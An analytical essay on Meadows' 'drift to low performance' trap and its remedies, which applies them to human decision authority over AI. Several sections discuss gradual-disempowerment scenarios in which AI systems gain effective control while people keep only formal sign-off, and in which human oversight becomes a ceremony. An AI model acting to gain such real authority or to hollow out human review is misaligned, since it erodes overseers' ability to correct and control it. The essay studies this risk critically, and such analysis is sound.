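# Fixed and best-performance standards as a remedy for drift to low performance, and their use for human authority over AI

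## What is drift to low performance, and what way out did Meadows propose?

Drift to low performance is a slow decline in which a person, company or government lowers a standard to match falling results. The lower standard leads to less effort, and results fall further. The name comes from Donella Meadows (1941–2001), a scientist and writer who modelled social and environmental systems and was lead author of *The Limits to Growth* (1972). *Thinking in Systems* (Meadows, 2009), a primer that colleagues published after her death, describes it as one of several "system traps", along with overgrazed commons and arms races. It is also called "eroding goals" or "drifting goals".

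Meadows proposed two ways out, which apply to standards of any kind. She did not address whether they could help people keep the power to decide as AI systems take over more decisions.

### How the trap works

The trap combines two kinds of feedback, both of which occur in a bank account. A person may work more hours when the balance falls below a comfortable level, and fewer when it grows large. Meadows calls this a balancing loop, in which the gap between a goal and the actual level drives the correction. Interest creates a reinforcing loop. The more money the account holds, the more interest the bank adds, and the more there is to earn interest the next year, so $100 at 10 percent becomes about $314 in twelve years. Reinforcing loops can also run downward.

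Now suppose the holder's idea of a comfortable balance can change. After some lean months, a balance that would once have alarmed the holder seems normal, so the holder takes on no extra work. The balance falls further, and that comes to seem normal too. The gap between the goal and the actual balance still closes, but only because the goal has fallen.

In Meadows' account of the trap, people normally respond to falling short of a goal by trying to improve. But they act on performance as they perceive it, and Meadows thinks they believe bad news more readily than good. They dismiss the best results as flukes and remember the worst, so performance seems lower than it is. They then lower the goal towards this perceived level, usually with the excuse that things are hardly worse than last year and everybody else is having trouble too. The lower goal leaves a smaller gap, so they make less effort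 and performance actually falls. Meadows' own jogging followed this pattern, with the target falling from six miles to four and then two before she stopped altogether.

It is not quite clear how much the drift depends on pessimism. Meadows writes that letting past performance influence standards sets up the loop, "especially if" people perceive that performance with a negative bias. This suggests that the bias speeds the drift but isn't strictly necessary to it. The Systems Thinker's *Introducing the Systems Archetypes*, an article on the same trap, gives more mundane reasons for lowering a goal. Corrective action takes money and attention, it may not work, its effects come late, and it can lead people to look for someone to blame. The article's example is a maker of potato snacks that speeds up its production lines and changes its cooking methods to save money. The company is focused on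 costs, and nobody there has too gloomy a view of the product. Sales slip for years, and the managers put this down to changing tastes. When they finally ask customers and investigate, they find that quality first fell short of the standard more than ten years earlier.

The decline also has to be slow. Meadows argues that a sudden plunge would set off an agitated response, but that people can forget how much better things used to be if the decline is gradual. This is why drift to low performance is also called the "boiled frog syndrome", after a story that Meadows admits may not be true.

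### The two antidotes

*Thinking in Systems* offers two antidotes: to "keep standards absolute, regardless of performance", or to "make goals sensitive to the best performances of the past" rather than the poorest. Under a fixed standard, results don't change the goal, so the pressure to improve remains after a bad year. Under a best-performance standard, only good results change the goal. A bad year is treated as a temporary setback, while a good one raises expectations, so the feedback loop that had lowered performance now raises it. Meadows prefers this second antidote, which she introduces in the summary as "even better".

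Meadows (1991) gives the same advice in an August newspaper column. She tells readers to "hold goals absolute" and to maintain the tension between what they have and what they want, however painful that is. To reverse a decline and start improving, they should "set your sights by your best performance, not your worst". Her jogging example shows that she means one's own best. Setting a standard by the best results of other people or organisations extends her idea and needs some care, because other people's results appear in her description of the trap mainly as an excuse for doing worse.

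Holding a goal fixed can also be a mistake. The Systems Thinker accepts that some goals were misdirected from the start and that circumstances sometimes call for flexibility. It says the key challenge is telling legitimate adjustment from real erosion. Meadows' two rules don't explain how to do that. They tell people not to lower a standard because results were poor, but they don't address proposals to lower it for a better reason.

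Meadows also does not test the remedy. Her examples illustrate decline, and the closest she comes to a success is a joke that a better jogging target might have led to marathons. Some of the examples do not fit the trap well. In one story from the 1991 column, an excellent car repair shop attracts more customers than it can handle, hires mechanics without time to choose or train them well, and raises its prices until it is no better than its competitors and the customers leave. Growth in demand causes the fall in quality, and the overload corrects itself in the end. The federal deficit fits better. A deficit of $100 billion had once been shameful, $200 billion later caused an uproar, and over $300 billion was now passing almost without comment. But the figures show only that outrage faded as deficits grew, not that the fading outrage made them grow or that a firmer standard would have stopped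 them.

### Clean water or a standard warning

The column's most useful example is beach pollution. The previous summer, it had led authorities to close American ocean beaches, or warn swimmers off them, at least 1,400 times. California had 338 closings. Maryland had none, because it did not close beaches. Some people were now suggesting national standards for closure. Meadows saw this as a classic case of drift, because people who would once have been outraged by any sewage on a beach were now asking for a uniform warning about it.

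A standard for the result sets how clean the water must be, while a standard for the warning sets when officials must close the beach. A country could meet the warning standard by closing every dirty beach on the right day, even as its coast got steadily dirtier. Still, Meadows is perhaps too critical of the warning standard. Nobody could learn anything about Maryland's water from its zero, and without a common test it was hard to tell which states were falling short. In the book, Meadows calls missing information one of the most common causes of malfunction in systems. A closure rule does harm if it replaces the demand for clean water, but it can also provide the evidence that demand depends on.

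A later passage in the same book seems to conflict with a remedy that consists of standards. Meadows ranks twelve places to intervene in a system by their power and puts numbers last, a category that includes standards, taxes and subsidies. Meadows estimates that perhaps 99 percent of attention goes to these numbers, but sees little leverage in them. After decades of the strictest air pollution standards in the world, the air in Los Angeles was less dirty but still not clean.

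Meadows ranks numbers last on her list of twelve leverage points, but makes an exception for those that set off something higher on the list. She says the goals of a system are numbers "that can make big differences", and she ranks the goal of a whole system third. So moving the pollution level at which a beach closes is a weak intervention, while changing what the authorities are trying to achieve may be a strong one. The antidotes also seem to alter the reinforcing loop itself, because they change what is allowed to move the number, and Meadows ranks such loops well above standards. That is an inference, though, and Meadows calls the list a work in progress. A standard that nobody has to act on would still rank at the bottom, however firmly people held to it.

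### Human authority as the thing that drifts

For AI, the performance that might decline is human decision authority, meaning people's power to make, refuse, change or reverse a decision that an AI system would otherwise settle. This authority can decline without any change in the rules, because the right to decide is different from effective control over decisions. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the first formal authority and the second real authority, also known as effective authority.

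In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects whose merits neither knows at first. The boss has probability *E* of learning enough to judge them, and the subordinate has probability *e*. An informed boss picks the project he likes best. An uninformed boss approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, which is the right choice if their aims overlap enough, because choosing blindly could be worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If the boss can judge half of all cases and the subordinate nine in ten, the subordinate settles 45 percent of them. If overload cuts the boss's share to one case in ten, the figure rises to 81 percent, even though the boss's right to overrule does not change. Aghion and Tirole list urgency as another cause of this loss of control, and neither cause requires a lazy boss or a scheming subordinate.

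Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to AI. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them can gain real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) adds that approval is meaningful only if the person giving it can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation. Otherwise the approval may be a ceremony, and the person may take the blame for outcomes they did not control. As in the beach example, a rule that a bank must tell customers when a machine has refused their loan is a standard for the warning, whereas a rule that someone at the bank must be able to reverse the refusal concerns the result.

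Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the broadest argument that human authority will decline. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. People steer all three deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because firms need workers and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose ground to companies that do not, and a loss in one area spreads to others, since the firms that gain from automation can use their money to shape law and public opinion. Elections might continue while politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, and even what the law is. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect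 such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it.

This is a disputed forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it, so dependence on AI or temporary delegation does not qualify.

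Kulveit and colleagues argue mainly from incentives. Meadows' trap would add a role for expectations. For example, a benefits office might let an AI system decide applications, subject to review by busy staff who overrule it less and less. After some years, applicants would no longer expect a person to reconsider their case, so few would ask, and the office would see little reason to pay for reviewers. The next office to automate would take this as the normal level of service. Each step would be small and would make the next easier to accept. Public acceptance of less human influence could drift in this way, but that is a hypothesis and needs its own evidence.

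The limited survey evidence leans against the drift hypothesis, which would predict growing acceptance of AI. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a representative two-wave study in Switzerland, reports that acceptance fell. In the United States, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72 percent of adults have used a major AI tool, up from 50 percent in November 2024, but that people still prefer humans to make consequential decisions. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports that the public knows more about AI than in 2024 but likes it less. However, these surveys cover only a few years, and the drift that Meadows describes is slow. They also record what people say they prefer, which may differ from what they will tolerate without objecting. A closer measure has only recently been introduced. According to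 the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector*, the organisation's 2025 Trust Survey added a question on whether people expect government agencies to keep human oversight and final decision-making authority in critical areas when they use AI.

A further difficulty is that serious people argue that humans should give up some decisions, whereas nobody argued that sewage would improve the beaches. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems, once it can do so safely. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they decide worse. Alexandr Wang of Meta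 publicly rejected any "handover" of society. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, recounts that Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. If people hand over driving because machines do it more safely, one observer may see an eroded standard and another a sensible correction, and Meadows' account of the trap does not settle which is right.

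## Why would a fixed or best-performance standard stop the drift?

Meadows described drift to low performance in words, without equations. A small model makes it easier to see what a fixed or best-performance standard would have to change to stop the decline. The model is only an illustration. Other equations would also fit her description, and the numbers do not come from any real organisation.

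### The trap in two equations

Let *P* be performance and *S* the standard, on an index where both start at 100. Performance loses *d* points a year if nobody does anything about it, because equipment wears out and trained people leave. People also work to close the gap between the standard and performance, and the correction time *Tp* determines how quickly they close it:

change in *P* per year = (*S* − *P*) / *Tp* − *d*

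Before subtracting the loss, a gap of 5 points produces 5 points of improvement a year if the correction time is one year, and 2.5 points a year if it is two years.

The standard moves too. With a bad-news bias of *b* points, people see performance as *P* − *b* and revise the standard towards that. The revision takes a time *Ts*:

change in *S* per year = (*P* − *b* − *S*) / *Ts*

Some evidence supports an equation of this kind. Lant (1992), in *Aspiration Level Adaptation*, studied groups acting as the top managers of simulated companies. Their goals over time supported a model in which a new goal depends on the old goal and on how far performance missed or beat it. *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization* found the same two effects in a real company. These findings support the idea that standards follow results, but not the further idea that people see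 those results as worse than they are.

After a while, *S* and *P* fall side by side at the same speed. Call that speed *v* and the constant gap between them *G*. The first equation gives *v* = *G*/*Tp* − *d*, and the second gives *v* = −(*G* + *b*)/*Ts*. Eliminating *G* leaves

*v* = −(*b* + *d* *Tp*) / (*Ts* + *Tp*)

With a correction time of 1 year, a revision time of 3 years, a loss of 4 points a year and a bias of 4 points, performance drifts down by (4 + 4)/(3 + 1), or 2 points a year. The standard stays 2 points above performance, so correction adds 2 points a year, while the loss is 4. Increasing the revision time to 9 years slows the drift to 0.8 points a year, but the drift never stops completely as long as the standard keeps following performance down.

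### Does the bad-news bias matter?

There is something odd about this example. People believe that performance is 6 points below the standard, because they see it as 4 points worse than it is, yet they work only hard enough to close the true gap of 2. This could happen if different people did the two jobs. A maintenance crew might work from instrument readings, for instance, while a board revised the targets on the strength of its impressions. If the same people do both, it is more natural to assume that their effort answers the gap they perceive:

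change in *P* per year = (*S* − *P* + *b*) / *Tp* − *d*

The bias then cancels out exactly in the long run, because it still lowers the standard but also makes the remaining shortfall look larger. If *H* is the perceived gap, the two equations become *v* = *H*/*Tp* − *d* and *v* = −*H*/*Ts*, and the drift is *d* *Tp* / (*Ts* + *Tp*), or 1 point a year.

Whether the bias matters as much as Meadows suggests depends on whether effort responds to the true gap or the perceived gap, which she leaves open. If effort responds to the true gap, the bias doubles the speed of the decline in this example, and it would cause a decline even if performance had no tendency to fall by itself. If effort responds to the perceived gap, the natural loss causes all of the decline. In both cases, the drift occurs even without the bias, provided that performance needs upkeep and the standard follows performance.

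### What a fixed standard changes

Consider the version in which effort responds to the true gap, but with the standard fixed at 100. Performance falls at first, but each point lost adds a point to the yearly effort. When the gap reaches 4 points, effort equals the loss and performance settles at 96. Under the drifting standard, the gap never exceeded 2 points.

A fixed standard therefore ends the slide but leaves a permanent gap equal to *d* *Tp*. This gap can exist without anyone being lazy or incompetent. People make an effort only when there is a shortfall, so some shortfall has to remain to keep them offsetting the loss. Meadows describes the same effect in heating, where a room with its thermostat set to 18°C settles slightly below 18°C because heat leaks out while the furnace is replacing it. People learn to set the thermostat a little higher than the temperature they want. In the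 model, a standard of 104 would hold performance at 100. Faster correction would also help, since halving *Tp* halves the gap.

Another way to remove the gap is to treat upkeep as routine. In *A Comprehensive Model of Goal Dynamics in Organizations*, Barlas and Yasarcan simulate managers who estimate how much performance is being lost and add that amount to the effort needed to close the gap. Performance then reaches the standard and stays there. Closing the gap matters because a lasting gap can create pressure to lower the standard.

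Pessimism lowers a drifting standard, but it is useful under a fixed one if people respond to a perceived gap by working harder. With a bias of 4 points, performance settles at exactly 100 because people keep working to close a 4-point shortfall that does not exist.

A partly fixed standard can also stop the decline. Suppose managers set the standard by giving half the weight to the original 100 and half to performance as they perceive it, while effort again depends on the true gap between standard and performance. The standard then settles at 92 and performance at 88. If the original standard gets only a quarter of the weight, performance settles at 72. In this model, any lasting weight on the original standard eventually stops the decline, but a small weight stops it at a level few people would call a success.

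### Aiming above present performance

As part of the second antidote, Meadows suggests replacing the downbeat bias in perception with an upbeat one. In the model, people who think performance is better than it is set a higher standard, but they also believe that they have nearly reached it. If their effort depends on the gap they perceive, the upbeat bias cancels out, as the downbeat one did, and performance still falls by 1 point a year.

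The antidote works better if people measure performance accurately and put the ambition into the standard. Let the standard aim *u* points above measured performance. The yearly change becomes

*v* = (*u* − *d* *Tp*) / (*Ts* + *Tp*)

Performance rises only if *u* is greater than *d* *Tp*, which is 4 in the example. With *u* = 8, performance gains 1 point a year. With *u* = 4 it stays level in the long run, and with *u* = 2 it still loses half a point a year, although people always aim to do better than they do now. The version with *u* = 8 also has a larger permanent gap than the fixed standard. Its target stays 5 points above performance, so people fall short every year even though they are improving.

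A standard equal to the best past result rises with each new record. If the record is 100, performance slips to 96 and stays there, as it would under a fixed standard of 100. The organisation sets a new record only if a favourable year lifts the result more than 4 points above its usual level. If one year's result is 102, the standard rises to 102 and performance later settles at 98. One good year has then produced a lasting gain, but a record caused by a measurement error would raise the standard just as much.

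The Systems Thinker describes a similar upward version, "soaring" goals, in which people raise the goal each time they meet it. In the model, people who responded only to the gap would never meet the goal. They would also need a lucky year, or routine upkeep of the kind Barlas and Yasarcan give their managers.

### When effort reaches its limit

In the model so far, effort grows with the gap without limit. Real organisations have a limited number of trained people and a limited budget. Suppose that correction cannot exceed 3 points a year while the loss is still 4. Under a fixed standard of 100, effort reaches its limit after about 17 months, and performance then falls by 1 point a year. Raising the standard to 120 would make no lasting difference, because effort is already at its limit. Similarly, Meadows' heated room gets colder on a very cold night if the house is leaky, even with the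 furnace at full power.

The table gives the position after ten years for the main cases. In the last three, effort answers the true gap.

| How people set the standard | Performance | Standard | Yearly change in performance by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows perceived performance; effort answers the true gap | 78.5 | 80.5 | −2 |
| Follows perceived performance; effort answers the perceived gap | 90.8 | 89.8 | −1 |
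| Fixed at 100 | 96.0 | 100 | 0 |
| Aims 8 points above measured performance | 106.3 | 111.3 | +1 |
| Fixed at 100; correction cannot exceed 3 points a year | 88.4 | 100 | −1 |

Even with limited capacity, the fixed standard halves the speed of the decline if people base their effort on the true gap. If they base it on the perceived gap, the fixed standard may not slow the decline. Under the same 3-point limit, performance is then 90 after ten years whether the standard is fixed or drifting. An accurate measurement would show performance 10 points below the fixed standard but slightly above the drifting one, which has fallen to about 89.

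The limit seems especially relevant to human decision authority. Suppose a benefits office must have a person properly review every refusal its AI system proposes. If proposed refusals increase faster than the office can train reviewers, keeping the rule strict will not get them all properly reviewed. The office would need more reviewers or fewer proposed refusals. The strict rule could still expose the shortage, but only if someone counted the reviews that were done properly.

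### What published simulations add

Many simulations of drifting goals reproduce the trap without testing a remedy. In isee systems' *Drifting Goals* (2016), an article from a maker of simulation software, a sales department cuts prices whenever it falls behind an unrealistic target. Customers come to expect the lower price, and further cuts no longer speed up sales. The model includes no more fundamental solution, so it cannot show whether holding the price would have worked. *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime* is closer to real conditions because its model's values are based on interviews, observations, archives and statistical estimates. Its hypothesis is that services are prone to eroding standards because they are intangible and depend heavily on labour. This explains why the trap might be common, but does not test Meadows' antidotes.

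Bagodi and Mahanty (2021), in *Drifting the goals archetype*, compare responses to a shortfall by simulating a case from the Indian motorcycle and scooter industry. Managers who took corrective action without lowering the goal did better in the long run, even when current performance was poor. This agrees with Meadows, although the managers who did better also took corrective action. Keeping the goal alone would presumably have gained them little.

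Barlas and Yasarcan give the most detailed test, and their results are less favourable to a fixed standard. In their simulations, performance starts at 100 and can reach at most 1,000. The organisation can improve by up to 15 points a day and lose up to 10. Management states a goal, but the staff pursue an implicit goal of their own, which they form from past performance. If they ignore the stated goal once the project is under way, the implicit goal erodes and the programme fails. If they give the stated goal half the weight, performance dips and then recovers fully, rather than stopping at a lower level as in the small model above, because these managers also work to replace the estimated loss and have no bad-news bias.

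Barlas and Yasarcan regard this certain recovery as unrealistic, so they add a deadline of 200 days. Staff are fully motivated while the ratio of the time they need to the time they have left is below about 0.7, and give up completely when it reaches about 2. They also judge their performance over a 12-day horizon. With these additions, a slightly more ambitious standard can end in a much worse result. A fixed goal of 400 succeeds, but a goal of 450 produces a recovery followed by collapse. With a goal of 600, performance stagnates before the staff give up.

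Their proposed solution is an adaptive goal, which management lowers if performance stalls and raises as it improves. Starting from a goal of 900, this policy brings performance to about 500 in 200 days, better than any of the three fixed goals. Given 500 days, it reaches 1,000. Meadows' first antidote forbids lowering a goal because results are poor. But the adaptive goal has something in common with the second antidote, because it always stays above present performance, at first by at least 45 points.

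The collapse under a fixed goal follows from Barlas and Yasarcan's assumptions about motivation, and they chose many of the model's values because those values seemed reasonable. An experiment with human participants makes part of the assumption more credible. In *Stretch goals and the distribution of organizational performance*, Gary, Yang and colleagues (2017) gave people either moderate or very ambitious goals for running a simulated company. The ambitious goals did not improve performance on average, but they made results more variable and weakened commitment to the goal. According to INFORMS's *New study shows setting stretch goals in organizations undermines organizational performance*, about 80 percent of participants missed the ambitious goals, and many replaced them with lower goals of their own. Those participants worked toward their own goals even though the official standard stayed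 fixed, so in the small model, fixing *S* only works if *S* is the standard people actually use.

*Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations* (Denrell, Zeijen and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model to compare a fixed standard with one that depends on other people's results, which none of these studies does directly. Each person in the model uses one of many options, with a payoff between 0 and 1, and switches to a random new option if the payoff falls below a standard. In every period, each payoff has a probability *q* of changing to a new random value. The best fixed standard is 1/(1 + √*q*), which is also the average performance under that standard. It is lower when conditions are less stable, falling from about 0.83 if 4 percent of payoffs change in each period to 0.67 if 25 percent change.

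Standards based on the group's average or a person's rank do exactly as well as the fixed one when each is set at its best level. The average-based standard has a practical advantage, because its best level is always "at least average", so managers don't need to know how quickly conditions are changing. This result doesn't support Meadows' preference for the second antidote. But the test is indirect, because the model compares people with each other rather than with their own past, and nobody's standard erodes in it.

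Setting a standard at the wrong level does more harm than choosing the wrong type. Denrell and colleagues' formula gives an average performance of 0.5 for a fixed standard of 1, the same as having no standard, because people keep abandoning good options in search of a perfect one. Aiming to match the best has nearly the same effect. If 4 percent of payoffs change in each period and everybody insists on being in the top 5 percent, average performance is only about 0.52. The best rank-based standard in those conditions is much lower, requiring people only to do better than the bottom sixth of the group.

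## Does tying a standard to the best performers work?

In Denrell and colleagues' model, people who fall short of a standard can only try another option at random. Researchers have tested best-performance standards most directly in medicine, where the remedy is often more obvious. For example, a doctor who learns that colleagues vaccinate more of their patients can vaccinate more too.

### A trial with 70 doctors

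*Improving Quality Improvement Using Achievable Benchmarks for Physician Feedback* (Kiefe, Allison and colleagues, 2001) reports a randomised trial involving 70 doctors in Alabama and 2,978 of their patients, all of whom had diabetes and used Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people. In December 1996 the researchers divided the doctors at random into two groups of 35. Both groups took part in the same improvement programme, which included chart reviews and feedback on each doctor's own performance. One group also learned what the top performers among their peers had achieved, a figure called the achievable benchmark.

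Flu vaccination rose from 40 to 58 percent of patients in the benchmark group and from 40 to 46 percent in the other group. The final odds of vaccination were 58 to 42, or about 1.38, in the benchmark group and 46 to 54, or about 0.85, in the other. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.62. Kiefe and colleagues report a ratio of 1.57 after adjusting for earlier care and for patients sharing doctors.

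| Care the patient received | Odds ratio, benchmark group against the other | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccination | 1.57 | 1.26–1.96 |
| Foot examination | 1.33 | 1.05–1.69 |
| Test of long-term glucose control | 1.33 | 1.04–1.69 |
| Cholesterol test | 1.40 | 1.08–1.82 |
| Triglyceride test | 1.40 | 1.09–1.79 |

An odds ratio of 1.33 is a moderate effect. If half the patients in one group had a foot examination, about 57 percent would have one in the other group. The last two results are weaker than they look, because they became statistically significant only after a further adjustment for the doctors' characteristics.

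This is good evidence that a top-performer benchmark can improve on ordinary feedback, but it is a much weaker test of Meadows' remedy. Care was improving in both groups, so the trial can't show whether a benchmark would have stopped a decline. Neither group had a fixed target, such as 80 percent, so it also can't show which of her two antidotes works better. The benchmark came from other doctors' results, whereas Meadows meant a person's own best. The five measures record what doctors did, so they don't show whether patients became healthier.

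It is also unclear whether the result would hold up elsewhere. *Testing feedback message framing and comparators to address prescribing of high-risk medications*, the plan for a later Canadian trial, said that nobody seemed to have replicated it.

### Calculating an achievable benchmark

The highest score is a poor best-performance standard because it often belongs to a provider with very few cases. A clinic with one patient can easily reach 100 percent. *Achievable benchmarks of care*, a paper on the method behind the Alabama trial, therefore requires a benchmark to be a level of excellence that providers have demonstrably reached, to be calculated from the data by a rule chosen in advance, and not to be unduly influenced by small providers.

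*"Best-in-Class" Comparison Group (BCCG) Methodology for Process of Care Performance Indicators*, by McCarthy and Guo, gives an example of 24 hospitals and clinics with a combined 707 heart attack patients who should have received aspirin. Of these patients, 525 (74 percent) received it.

The first step gives each facility an adjusted score. If *x* of its *d* patients received aspirin, the score is

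(*x* + 1) / (*d* + 2)

This is the rate the facility would have if it had treated two more patients, one correctly and one incorrectly. A facility that treated its only patient correctly scores 2/3, or 0.67. One that treated 21 of 23 correctly scores 22/25, or 0.88, so it ranks far above the first.

The second step is to go down the ranking until the facilities cover at least a tenth of all patients, which here is 71 patients. The fourth facility brings the total to 79, but two others have the same adjusted score, so all six count, for a total of 87 patients. The third step is to pool the unadjusted results of the six. They gave aspirin to 79 of their 87 patients, so the benchmark is 90.8 percent.

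The tenth is a share of patients, and reaching it here takes a quarter of the facilities. The correction for small numbers also makes little difference. Ranking the facilities by their actual rates would have put five small ones near the top, but the benchmark would have risen only to 92.2 percent, because pooling already gives small facilities little weight. The method needs only a count of cases and a count of successes, so it could also be applied to people's review of AI decisions if someone could define a success.

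Medicare later used this benchmark to rate groups of doctors for the public. According to the *Physician Compare Benchmark and Star Ratings Fact Sheet* (2019) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, a group at or above the benchmark gets five stars. CMS splits the distance between the benchmark and the lowest score into four equal ranges for the other ratings. With a benchmark of 90 and a lowest score of 50, a group would need 80 for four stars, 70 for three and 60 for two. CMS cites the Alabama trial as evidence that the benchmark improves care. But the trial tested feedback to doctors, and a public rating might affect them differently.

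### When does comparison with the best help?

Most feedback to health professionals uses a less demanding comparison. *Clinical performance comparators in audit and feedback* (Gude, Brown and colleagues, 2019) examined 146 randomised trials, of which 88 compared professionals with their peers. Thirty-seven used the average and seven used the top tenth. Only roughly half of the people compared with an average see a shortfall. The others appear to be doing fine, even if the whole profession is doing badly. In interview studies, some professionals saw no reason to improve because they were in the middle.

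The largest body of evidence favours comparing people with a higher standard than the average. The 2026 version of Cochrane's review *Audit and feedback* covers evidence up to June 2020 and includes 292 randomised trials in which researchers measured professionals' work and reported the results back to them. This feedback raised the share of cases in which professionals did the right thing by an average of 6.2 percentage points. The median gain was 2.7 points, and at least a quarter of the outcomes showed no gain. Feedback had larger effects in trials that compared people with top peers or a benchmark, while comparison with the average of all peers made no significant difference.

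That finding is less decisive than it sounds because it comes mainly from comparisons between trials, and trials that used a high benchmark may have differed in other ways too. The category also combines top peers with other kinds of benchmarks, so the finding can't separate the effect of a best-performance standard from that of a fixed one. The few direct comparisons are mixed. Gude and colleagues describe a trial in which naming the top performers in a discussion group of doctors did not make feedback more effective. They also describe an older analysis of 118 trials that found no benefit from adding peer comparisons.

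The Canadian trial went ahead, and McCleary, Desveaux and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Engagement is a necessary condition to test audit and feedback design features*. They sent 267 nursing home doctors reports about their prescribing of drugs that can cause falls. Some reports compared the doctor with the median in Ontario and others with the quarter of doctors who prescribed least. Six months later there was no difference between the groups. However, the doctors had to log in to get the report, and fewer than a third downloaded the first one. Their patients were also taking only 1.1 to 1.3 of the drugs on average at the start, which left little room for improvement. The trial is therefore better evidence about unread reports than about high standards, although most people in any large organisation could realistically never look at the standard set for them.

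The interviews are more informative, though only five doctors gave one. Some made less effort when they were close to the comparison figure, whichever figure they had received. One was content to prescribe no more than others in Ontario, and called this "good enough". Another, who had twice as many aggressive patients as other doctors, did not accept that the comparison was fair.

Both reactions fit a wider pattern. Gude and colleagues found that people reject a benchmark if they think their patients are harder to treat, and that low performers may disengage if the benchmark looks out of reach. One suggestion is to use the average as the benchmark for weaker performers and the top tenth for everyone else. This might keep more people trying, but it asks less of those who are doing worst, which is close to the trap Meadows described. It seems defensible as a step toward a common standard, but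 less so as a permanent arrangement.

Letting people choose their own targets carries a similar risk. They are more committed to a target they have set, but Gude and colleagues warn that they may adjust it to fit their performance. An external target avoids that, although it does little by itself. In *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?*, an analysis of the trials available by the end of 2010, Ivers, Grimshaw and colleagues (2014) estimated an improvement of 23 points when feedback came with both a target and a plan of action, and 11 points with a target alone. These figures are rough because they are based on only four and five comparisons, but they agree with the simulations in which a standard worked only if people could do something about the gap.

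Medicine offers almost no evidence on the upward drift that Meadows hoped for. Seventeen of Gude and colleagues' trials compared people with their own past performance, and 13 of these added another comparison because past performance doesn't show what level a person should reach. Some trials based targets on peers' results, but the researchers set each target once and never raised it. It is also unclear whether feedback keeps working when it is repeated. Ivers and colleagues found that frequent feedback was more effective, but the later Cochrane review found smaller effects with repeated delivery, contrary to its authors' expectations.

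### Two laws that copy the best

Governments have gone further than the medical trials and made the best performers' results compulsory for everyone else. Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in 1999, sets energy efficiency standards for cars, air conditioners, refrigerators and many other products. Officials find the most efficient product on the market, allow for the technical progress they expect, and make the result the standard for a target year, usually three to ten years ahead. A manufacturer complies if the average efficiency of the products it sells in that category meets the standard, so it can keep selling an inefficient model if its other models make up for it. When the target year arrives, officials can set a new standard based on the best product at that time.

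The measured gains were large. According to Japan's economy ministry, refrigerators became about 55 percent more efficient between 1998 and 2004, compared with the 30 percent it had expected. Air conditioners improved by 68 percent between 1997 and 2004, slightly more than the expected 66. No similar country without the programme offers a clean comparison, and some of the improvement would have happened anyway. Beating a target by a wide margin may also mean that the target was easy. Japan changed its official refrigerator test in 2006 because refrigerators used much more electricity in homes than in the laboratory, so part of their gain may have existed only in the test.

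The United States applies a similar idea to toxic air pollution. From 1970 the law required the Environmental Protection Agency to set limits that protected health with an ample margin of safety. This fixed standard was very hard to apply because nobody could identify a safe level for many carcinogens, and in twenty years the agency regulated only seven pollutants. In 1990 Congress listed 189 pollutants and changed how limits are set. For each type of industrial plant, the limit must now be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12 percent of existing plants, or by the best five if there are fewer than 30. A new plant must match the best similar plant. The agency sets this minimum without considering cost, but must consider cost before setting a stricter limit.

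Officials can set a limit based on the best performers without arguing about what is safe, and an industry can't easily call the limit impossible when some of its members already meet it. Small samples cause problems here too. A single test might fall on an unusually good day for a plant, so the agency adds an allowance for normal variation. With few test results, the allowance becomes large, and the limit can end up well above what the best plants usually emit.

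A 2012 rule set such limits for coal and oil power plants. The agency estimates that their mercury emissions were 86 percent lower in 2017 than in 2010. The rule probably caused much of the drop, because many plants installed new controls to comply with it, but cheap natural gas was also closing coal plants in those years. Unlike Top Runner's standards, the American limits don't have to be tightened as the best performers improve, so over time they work much like fixed standards. The agency must review each standard every eight years, but a federal appeals court held in 2013 that it need not recalculate the 12 percent average when it does.

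### The ratchet effect

A standard that rises with performance gives people a reason to hold back. Weitzman (1980) analysed this problem, which economists call the ratchet effect, in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*. It was familiar from Soviet factories, where planners raised the next year's plan if managers beat the current one. Managers who expected this avoided beating the plan by much.

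Suppose a worker can make up to 10 units a year. The worker earns a wage of 5 a year plus a bonus of 1 for each unit above the target, and has to meet the target to keep the job. The worker finds making each unit as unpleasant as losing 0.5 in pay. The first year's target is 6, and the second year's target is the number of units the worker made in the first.

If the worker makes 10 units in both years, the bonus is 4 in the first year and nothing in the second. If the worker makes 6 and then 10, the bonus is nothing in the first year and 4 in the second. Both plans pay the same total bonus, but the second takes 16 units of work instead of 20. After subtracting the cost of effort, the worker is left with 6 by holding back in the first year and 4 by working hard in both. If the target were fixed at 6 for both years, the worker would have no reason to hold back and would make 10 units each year,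 which would leave 8.

Weitzman's model shows how the effect depends on the speed at which the target moves. Let the bonus be *b* per unit, and let the target move each year by a fraction *λ* of the gap between it and the latest result. An extra unit earns *b* now. It also raises the next target by *λ*, the one after that by *λ*(1 − *λ*), and so on, and each rise reduces a future bonus. If the worker discounts future money at a rate *r*, the extra unit is really worth

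*b* × *r* / (*r* + *λ*)

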